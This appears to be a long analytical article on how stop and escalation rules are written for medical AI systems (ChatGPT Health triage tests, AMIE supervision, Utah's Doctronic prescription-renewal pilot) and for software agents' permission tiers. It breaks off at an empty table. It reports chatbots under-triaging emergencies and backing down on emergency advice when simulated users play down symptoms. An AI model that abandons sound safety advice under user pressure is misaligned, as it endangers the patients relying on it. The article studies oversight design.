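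OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about one message in 2,000. At that rate, even a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise about 22 false alarms for each true one. OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

A later update deals with warning signs spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note and how long the model should consider it. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 70% to 97%.

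### How far physicians agree about emergencies

OpenAI also built HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health, for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. One of HealthBench's themes is when a chatbot should refer someone to emergency care.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 482 conversations on this theme. A majority of physicians agreed on a category for 453 of them: 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 were emergencies only under certain conditions. The other 29 had no clear majority.

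Majority agreement can hide a lot of dissent. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked at how individual physicians marked chatbots' answers. The physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the emergency-referral cases and 22.5% of cases overall. They judged that an answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, though not by a huge margin.

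Little of the disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. A chatbot that first asks for the missing facts might therefore avoid some arguments about its threshold.

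### The first test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. OpenAI said more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and that this feedback had shaped how urgently the product encourages users to see a clinician.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York started testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and pulse. They made 16 variants of each version, changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the problem, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

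This produced 960 answers. For each, the chatbot had to pick one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct levels using medical guidelines, and their independent choices matched closely. In half of the 60 written cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Correct advice | Answers | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
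| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% | – |

The chatbot told 33 of the 64 emergency patients to see a doctor within a day or two. Twenty-eight of these answers were about an asthma attack, and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In some of the asthma answers, the chatbot pointed out a warning sign and then said it was reassuring that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

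The false alarms came from complaints such as a sore throat or harmless palpitations. When the chatbot had only symptoms and history, it gave overly urgent advice in 95% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, compared with 34% when it also had measurements. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat don't have laboratory results, so the 95% figure is probably closer to what they would see.

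The 52% comes from only two medical conditions, so it is much less reliable than the 960 answers suggest. As one of the journal's referees pointed out, changing the patient's race, gender and so on mostly made little difference to the advice, so these variations added few separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that the emergency sample was small. They had also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked.

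### The suicide-crisis message

ChatGPT Health has a separate trigger for suicide risk. When it fires, a message headed "Help is available" appears below the answer, with a link to the American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios, again with and without measurements:

| Scenario | Patient mentions a method | Message shown, with measurements | Message shown, without |
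|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with an identified method | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Recent job loss | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Antidepressants haven't worked | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression, passive thoughts | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

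The suicide alert appeared in only 41 of 224 answers. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds*. The counts don't really support this. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who mentioned a method (17%) and 25 of 128 to patients who didn't (20%), and in each group nearly all of the alerts came from one scenario. "Erratic" would be a fairer description, though that is still a serious fault in a suicide alert.

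In the first row, the message appeared every time until the researchers added normal laboratory results, and then it never appeared. The chatbot gave the same advice on how soon to see a doctor with and without those results, so only the separate trigger had failed.

### Objections and retests

OpenAI told Gizmodo that ChatGPT Health was still improving and that the test looked at immediate triage decisions. OpenAI also argued that people are meant to use the product over several turns of conversation (DHInsights, 2026). The test did rule this out by instructing the chatbot to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask a question first.

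Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original written cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia. The results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases changed a lot with the format:

| Question | Answer | Not urgent enough |
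|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

In free text, the models typically told patients to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two AI judges had to assign this advice to one of the four levels, and they often chose "within 24–48 hours". The answer format can evidently create or hide failures. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in 0 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely.

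These results are a good reason to distrust any single error rate, but they don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Most answers from the other models also underrated the urgency of the asthma case without measurements, whatever the format. The physician who checked a sample of the scoring doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for that patient. The three physicians in New York had agreed closely with each other, but they had worked from the same guidelines.

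OpenAI is right that a chatbot should be able to ask questions, but a longer conversation gives the user more chances to talk it out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma with simulated users. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, then backed down when the user played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. In tests for a deployment in Kenya, the emergency advice withstood this in 2 of 9 scenarios before a revision. Afterwards, the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions kept the advice every time.

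Chatbots also tend not to ask questions when they should. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patient histories in stages. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right next step. The correct answers in this test are less authoritative than the New York ones, because GPT-5.5 drafted them, a doctoral student in public health screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

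You et al. found that the wording of the trigger greatly affects when a model asks for more information. They tested two wordings on the same cases with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible action. When Jev had to choose between asking for information and three levels of care, it asked in 3 of the 37 cases that needed more information. When the researchers asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev flagged 36 of those 37 cases, but also 54 of the 98 that already had enough. Neither wording works well as a stop rule, and a rule writer who tested only one would get a misleading picture of the model.

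Newer models seem to do better on some tasks, although nobody in these studies repeated the full ChatGPT Health test:

- *Respiratory illness.* ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. It was too urgent in about 5% of all answers.
- *Non-emergencies in HealthBench.* You and colleagues found that GPT Sol, an OpenAI model, recommended immediate emergency care in only 3 of 134.
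- *Depression in old age.* In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases.

The product's model has also changed. The version tested in January 2026 ran on a small GPT-5 model, and paying users later got GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The January results are therefore a poor guide to how the current product behaves.

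### Bad criteria or bad application

The crisis messages seem to be missing because the software that decides when to show them misapplied its rule. No clinician would write a rule that hides a crisis line from a suicidal patient whose blood tests are normal. The software probably failed to detect the warning sign among the other details.

The ketoacidosis results support the same conclusion. Given only the symptoms, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 answers. When it also had laboratory results confirming the condition, it told the patient to wait in 5 of 16. Stronger evidence of danger led to less urgent advice, and a written rule that required this would make no sense.

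The asthma error is harder to explain. If the correct advice is the emergency department, the chatbot either lacked a rule about inhalers that stop working or failed to apply it. If same-day care is acceptable, as the Australian physician thought, the chatbot's threshold was only slightly too high. OpenAI describes its guides but doesn't reproduce them, so outsiders can't check what they include about a patient like this. Anyone who opened the amiodarone rule in Boston could find the outdated code, but a trained model has no equivalent line to inspect.

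Some failures suggest that a hazard was missing from the criteria. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 answers that were not urgent enough for psychiatric emergencies, 17 of them about patients whose mental state was deteriorating. In one case, a confused young man was wandering barefoot on a busy road, and a chatbot gave too much weight to the absence of a suicide plan or violence. A list of psychiatric dangers that included only suicide and violence would produce this mistake.

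The many false alarms about minor complaints may come from how clinicians contribute. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that physicians review example answers and point out, among other things, where the model should more directly encourage someone to seek care. A physician reviewing one answer at a time has little reason to think about the thousands of needless appointments the same advice could cause. This is only a guess, but it fits the pattern of rules written by people who never have to deal with the resulting false alarms.

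### Four stop criteria at a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of it at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctor received the transcript and a summary.

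Seven physicians took turns watching the chats live through a shared screen. They had instructions to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- There was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others.
- The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

One hundred patients finished the chat, and the main analysis covered the 98 who also attended their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation.

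This doesn't mean that the rate of stops is zero. If each conversation has a probability p of needing one, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − p)^98. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 3.0%

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With no stops in 98 cases, that upper limit is roughly 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops if every patient had used AMIE.

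Even this limit holds only if later patients and versions resemble those in the study. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality. But each model handled only about 50 chats, so the limit for either one is around 6%.

The patients were also a lower-risk group. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. The criterion about harm to self or others was therefore unlikely to apply. During the chat, two patients turned out to belong to the excluded groups, because the reason recorded for their visit didn't match what they wanted to discuss. An automatic rule that relied on the recorded reason would have let both through.

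### Leaving the trigger to the supervisor

The clinical harm criterion relies on an expert to stop the chat if something looks dangerous, so it isn't really a trigger that software could run. Its big advantage over the written rules in the other cases is that nobody has to foresee the hazard. A physician who has never thought about a particular drug combination may still recognise the danger when a patient mentions it. The criterion also kept working when the model changed, because it didn't depend on the model.

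The most obvious drawback is the amount of physician time required. A doctor had to watch each chat from start to finish and then talk to the patient. That is reasonable in a trial of 100 people, but it defeats much of the purpose of a system meant to relieve a shortage of doctors.

Another drawback is that the threshold for a stop depends on the supervisor. Supervisors spoke up on three occasions without recording a stop. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient didn't have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A more cautious supervisor could have seen a potential for clinical harm in either of the first two cases, and the study would then have reported a stop. Given how often physicians disagreed about emergency referrals in HealthBench, this is quite likely to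 happen in a larger study. Only one supervisor watched each chat, so the study has no figures on how often two would agree.

It is also hard to measure what share of dangerous conversations a human supervisor notices. If supervisors noticed only half of them, an upper limit of 3% on the rate of stops would imply an upper limit of 6% on the rate of dangerous conversations. A physician who has sat through dozens of uneventful chats may well pay less attention to the next one. As one precaution, the researchers paused the study after the first ten patients and reviewed every transcript to check that supervision was working.

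Finally, the next system can't use a judgement made on the spot unless somebody writes it down. A company wrote triggers for Utah's prescription renewals that software can run without a doctor present and outsiders can test on invented patients. AMIE's supervisors could have built a similar set by recording the reason for each remark, as the pathologist in Sydney turned each correction into a rule. With three remarks in 100 chats, though, this would have been a slow way to build a rulebook.

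### Holding back advice until a physician approves

Google has also tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that doesn't need anyone to watch the interview live. It interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient, and a physician edits or approves them before the patient sees anything.

In a simulation published in 2025, Google's researchers used patient actors to compare g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who were also barred from giving advice. Across 60 scenarios, g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians at taking histories and proposing diagnoses and plans. Reviewing its work also took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in an earlier study. The comparison probably underrates the clinicians, because they don't normally work under that restriction.

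With this arrangement, the software no longer has to identify dangerous cases, because every case goes to a physician. It only has to identify what counts as individual advice, which is much easier. But the physician has to review every patient, including everyone with a sore throat, and with a long queue there is a risk that they will approve cases by reflex.

A strict ban on individual advice could also delay urgent help. Someone who describes a stroke to g-AMIE needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance, but the ban would withhold that advice until a physician opened the file. The nearly hard stop in Philadelphia caused similar delays. A system like this would need a written list of emergencies that override the ban, and someone would have to decide what belongs on it.

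## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the rewriting of their escalation rules

Utah has begun to write lists of this kind for an AI system that already renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic, a health chatbot company, runs the system and wrote the first rules on when it must pass a request to a physician. Most of them were vague. In May 2026, four months after the launch and after complaints from doctors and pharmacists, the state proposed much more specific rules.

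### What the company agreed to

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement covers 192 drugs. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks this against pharmacy dispensing records held by the Surescripts network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If a renewal seems appropriate, the AI sends the pharmacy a prescription for another 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

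State law reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals, so Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the terms. Clinicians whose only role is to be named as the prescriber on record for the AI's renewals get similar protection. Patients who are harmed can still sue. The US drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves the state as the main outside check on the rules.

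Physicians review less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The escalation triggers stay the same throughout. The software must hand a case to a physician when its clinical complexity "exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

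The agreement doesn't give the thresholds or explain how the software measures complexity. If a tester posed as a patient on apixaban, mentioned one new bruise, and got the renewal, Doctronic could answer that one bruise was below the threshold, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise.

One trigger is precise enough that anyone could test it with a pair of invented records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

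Another stop doesn't refer the case to anyone. When the software can't read the label or match the name on it, the patient gets a polite refusal and an email address for technical support. This is a good way to avoid giving drugs to the wrong person, but a patient with a smudged label and three tablets left may run out. The nearly hard stop in Philadelphia had the same flaw.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no targets the company must meet before moving to the next phase. The measures include customer satisfaction and speed but not a count of missed hazards, although the company must report any harm it learns of.

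### From thresholds to questions

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed new rules for a handful of drugs, which it had developed with clinical experts:

| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which make clots less likely | Screening questions before each refill, with any "yes" going to a physician; a 30-day first supply; a physician visit around day 90, then reviews twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
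| Prednisone, a steroid, in long-term use | Physician visit at day 60, then every quarter |
| Short courses of steroids | No automatic renewal |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms, and similar drugs | Removal from the list |

The screening questions cover about ten items. Five are signs of bleeding, such as coughing up blood, and the others are symptoms of a bleed in the brain, a new anti-inflammatory painkiller, new aspirin, a recent procedure and a planned one. For each of the three drugs, a tester could invent ten patients with a single "yes" each and require that all 30 reach a physician. One more patient per drug, with no "yes" and up-to-date laboratory results, would show whether the system can still renew a prescription. Physicians could write these cases without knowing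 how the software works, and engineers could run them after every update.

Each case should come in several wordings, some with reassuring details added, like the normal laboratory results that hid ChatGPT Health's suicide message.

Sending every "yes" to a physician will cause plenty of false alarms. Suppose 3% of patients with no dangerous bleeding say "yes" to any given question, perhaps because they bumped into a table. With ten questions and independent answers, the share who trigger at least one is

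1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

Real answers overlap, so the true share would be somewhat lower. But 3% may be optimistic for the question about bruises.

Patients may also learn which answers cause delays. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Someone who had to wait for a physician because of a small bruise might not mention the next one. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's Medical Licensing Board, raised the general problem at its May meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The AI has to work without anything a patient leaves out, on purpose or not. The requirement for laboratory results is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the patient's answers.

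Specific rules can also leave things out. The October 2025 list includes ticagrelor, in the same class as clopidogrel, but the memorandum doesn't mention ticagrelor. Unless someone had already removed it from the list, a patient taking it who reported black stools would be protected only by the old, vague trigger. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes laboratory tests for chlorthalidone. It also notes that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, but proposes no rule for it.

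Before building any of this, an engineer would need to ask how old a "current" laboratory result can be and which drugs count as antiarrhythmics. The office wants to remove flecainide and "the antiarrhythmic class more broadly", but the standard classification of these drugs includes beta blockers such as metoprolol. Many people taking the blood pressure drugs on the list take a beta blocker. The experts surely didn't mean to exclude them all, but someone who followed the wording literally would.

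The office considered requiring a link to the patient's medical record but decided only to encourage it, partly because 22% of Utah adults, by one estimate, have no primary care provider. A patient on apixaban who declines the link may have no laboratory results on file. Under the proposed rule, the system would then have to stop, even if the patient is in good health.

It is probably best to keep both kinds of rule. A broad instruction to escalate complications at least applies to ticagrelor and to any drug that Doctronic adds later, while the named questions give testers something to check. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe, and each will need its own questions.

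### Clinicians who approved the list and clinicians who objected

Doctronic's own clinicians reviewed the drug list first. Several Utah physicians and pharmacists then checked it for the state before the launch, and Doctronic removed the additional drugs they recommended cutting as too risky. They and other medical reviewers also suggested many changes to the pilot's safeguards, and the state adopted many of them, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

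The state did not consult the Medical Licensing Board, which advises it on regulating doctors. Smith said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news coverage of its January launch (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Two of the three who didn't sign represent the public, so all but one of the board's clinicians signed.

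In the letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new interactions. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals before any program starts.

The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also pointed out that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its next meeting, in May.

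The state was right that physician review protects patients in phase one, but that doesn't answer an objection to renewals without it. The letter was also weak because it named no drug and no condition under which the AI should stop, so an engineer could have acted on it only by switching the system off. Individual members of the medical and pharmacy boards provided the useful detail when they publicly raised concerns about particular drugs. The office answered those concerns almost drug by drug in its memorandum.

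Flecainide and apixaban had therefore passed two clinical reviews before other clinicians objected to how the pilot handled them. Experts often disagree about such lists, as the hospital panels on drug interactions did, so the reviewers weren't necessarily careless. Reviewers deciding whether a drug belongs on a list also tend to picture a typical patient, and a typical patient on apixaban is fine. They are more likely to think of bruises, black stools and an upcoming operation if asked when renewing apixaban would be dangerous.

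It is unusual for a regulator to write a stop rule, because it neither treats patients nor builds the software. Perrone reported in July that five AI specialists oversaw the pilot, none of them a doctor. They have to rely on others for medical knowledge, so the quality of their rules depends on whom they ask. But the regulator can make a company adopt a rule, which the Medical Licensing Board can't.

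The office also has reason to care about both needless stops and failures to stop. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Most of those deaths have nothing to do with renewals, but a needless stop can leave someone without a drug they need. A vendor worried about lawsuits over missed interactions has much less reason to consider that harm.

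The bleeding questions might have come before the launch if the board had been consulted earlier. One interviewee told Drug Topics (2026) that they hoped medical and pharmacy boards in other states would help write the rules before similar projects begin. The same person noted that a patient's regular doctor won't know the AI has renewed a prescription unless the doctor looks for it, a hazard that neither set of rules addresses.

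### The first results

The state has published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages, which work out as follows:

| Out of every 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
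| First physician agreed | 65.5 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician approved | 4.3 |
| Neither physician approved | 2.2 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **28** |
| Physician thought the escalation was warranted | 19.3 |
| Physician thought it was overcautious | 8.7 |

About 69% of the escalations were warranted, a far higher share than for most hospital alerts. Some of these were made because the patient needed new laboratory work, so "warranted" doesn't always mean the patient was in danger.

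The physicians' reviews can't establish the trigger's sensitivity, because the physicians could judge only what the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a patient with a slow stomach bleed would look the same on file as a healthy one and would be among the 65 or 66 whose renewals the first physician approved. Counting only the 2 renewals that neither physician approved as missed hazards would give a sensitivity of 90%, with the trigger catching 19 of about 21 cases that needed a physician. Counting every request for more information as a miss would lower that to 75%, but both figures would leave out any patient whose symptoms the AI failed to ask about.

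The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they knew what the AI had recommended. The sample is small too, since phase one was designed for 250 patients. If the results cover 200 requests, for example, the 2 in 100 would be about four requests.

The procedure for second opinions also makes the results look better. A second physician read a case only if the first had wanted more information, so the second opinion could only raise the approval rate. It rose from 91% to 97%. If a second physician had read all 72 renewals and wanted more information equally often, they would have objected to 6 or 7. Two of those would be the ones that neither physician approved, leaving about 4 objections among the renewals that the first physician approved. Both physicians would then have approved about 85% of the AI's recommendations.

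*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is mildly encouraging about the AI's judgement, but physicians who read the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same things.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and the AI above "minor-to-moderate" risk. These results are what anyone would hope for while physicians check every renewal. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

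In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, told the board that agreement rates alone don't show the AI is safe to work independently. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses significant problems and warned that physicians may trust a computer's recommendation too readily. It urged the board to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence supports them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, had also objected in May that renewals often need individual judgement.

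The office's best reply is that ordinary renewals don't meet such a standard either. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that this defence is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and because missing test results matter most in long-term illness.

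To measure how often the AI misses hazards, a clinician from outside the company would have to interview patients afresh, without seeing the AI's notes, and check their medical records. The sample would have to include patients whose renewals the AI recommended. If 300 interviews with these patients found no missed hazard, the rule of three would put the AI's misses below about 1% of the renewals it recommends. This would be a fair amount of work, but much less than reviewing every renewal indefinitely.

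### Who may tune the system

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. However, in the data sheet that TechTarget quotes, the state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Tuning would be easy if the 9 overcautious escalations shared a feature that the 19 warranted ones lacked. Otherwise, a looser threshold will remove some of both. Suppose it removes all 9 overcautious escalations and 1 warranted one. By the opening section's rule for weighing errors, this is an improvement only if missing a case that needs a physician is less than nine times as bad as a needless review, which is almost certainly false for a possible bleed.

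It is unclear whether Doctronic would need permission to change its escalation rules. Changes to its proposal require written approval from the office's director, in consultation with the licensing division. But in the proposal Doctronic promises "regular updates" to safety parameters and doesn't state the thresholds, so it could raise one without changing the agreement. Dropping a question about bleeding would be much harder to do quietly, as long as the question is in the agreement. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, has warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the product first received.

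The later phases will also tend to make the system stop less often, as ripple-down rules would. In phase three, Doctronic analyses its escalated cases every quarter, but physicians read only 5–10% of the renewals. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 of them should have gone to a physician, reviewers would see one or two of those 20.

Financial incentives could also push in that direction. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A company that pays little when its system misses a bleed, but annoys a customer with every needless stop, has a reason to raise its thresholds for stopping. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, which may improve the stop rules as much as some of the clinical changes.

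A sensible policy would let Doctronic add a stop immediately but require written approval before it removes or loosens one. Physicians who don't work for the company should first judge whether the supposedly overcautious cases really were. Doctronic should also run the invented patients with bleeding through the old and new versions and show that every one still reaches a physician.

### What has changed since May

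The state seems to have adopted, or at least announced, only part of the May proposals. The slides, probably from June, show one drug as removed from Doctronic's list. They don't name it, though flecainide is the obvious candidate. They also mention better requirements for health records, clearer terms on liability and a "clarification of process on certain drugs". An outsider testing the apixaban rule couldn't tell from that phrase whether a single bruise should now send the request to a physician.

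The state has also started an independent evaluation and validation of Doctronic's data. It set up a working group with the Medical Licensing Board and asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Mello now sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI, along with pharmacists, physicians and other researchers. Some board members still think the consultation began with the wrong question. At a special meeting in June, James Sutton, a physician assistant, said the focus had started as "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes.

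Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, although Perrone had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The state's April letter also describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. If physicians review 1,000 renewals and find no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful renewals is probably below 0.3%, but it could be as high as 3% if they review only 100.

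In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state launched them with outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the wider programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

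*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, which has three stages of physician review. Its stop rules are harder to write than Doctronic's, because with a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for a while without serious trouble. Doctronic's most precise trigger compares the request with an existing prescription, which a patient with a new complaint doesn't have. For the acne pilot, somebody has to write triggers for a rash that isn't acne and for a patient who may be pregnant.

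## Permission rules for software agents, and what a new model does to them

If engineers can write good stop rules for any AI system, it should be for one that writes and runs code. An engineer can't be expected to know which rashes aren't acne, but the engineers who write a coding system's stop rules are experts in programming, and many of them use the system every day and have to put up with its false alarms.

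Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can delete a folder, whereas a chatbot can only tell a programmer which command to use. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface.

### Triggers that work in any field

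Engineers tend to write four kinds of trigger for agents:

- The next action is irreversible, such as wiping a disk.
- The agent's confidence is low.
- The agent is about to spend more than a set amount.
- The action is on a list, such as changing a password.

The best argument for letting engineers write these rules is that the rules require little knowledge of any particular field. A mistaken $5,000 payment is a problem whatever it was for. Engineers also know which actions software can undo, and they can test a trigger on thousands of logged actions before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, about an agent that uses websites, describes sorting actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying the wrong shoes is annoying, so the agent has to ask before it completes a purchase.

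OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from the period of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, turned this into a three-level list. For a few actions, such as the last step of changing a password, the user has to take over. For others, the agent must ask immediately before acting, even if the user has already requested the task. For a third group, such as uploading files, permission in the original request is enough.

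Deleting a file, sending a payment and changing a drug dose all fall in the middle group, where the agent asks every time. Two other published rule sets treat these actions differently. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the default list for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an example policy that nobody has yet tried in production.

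| Action | OpenAI's guide | Claude Code's default list | Cheng and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|
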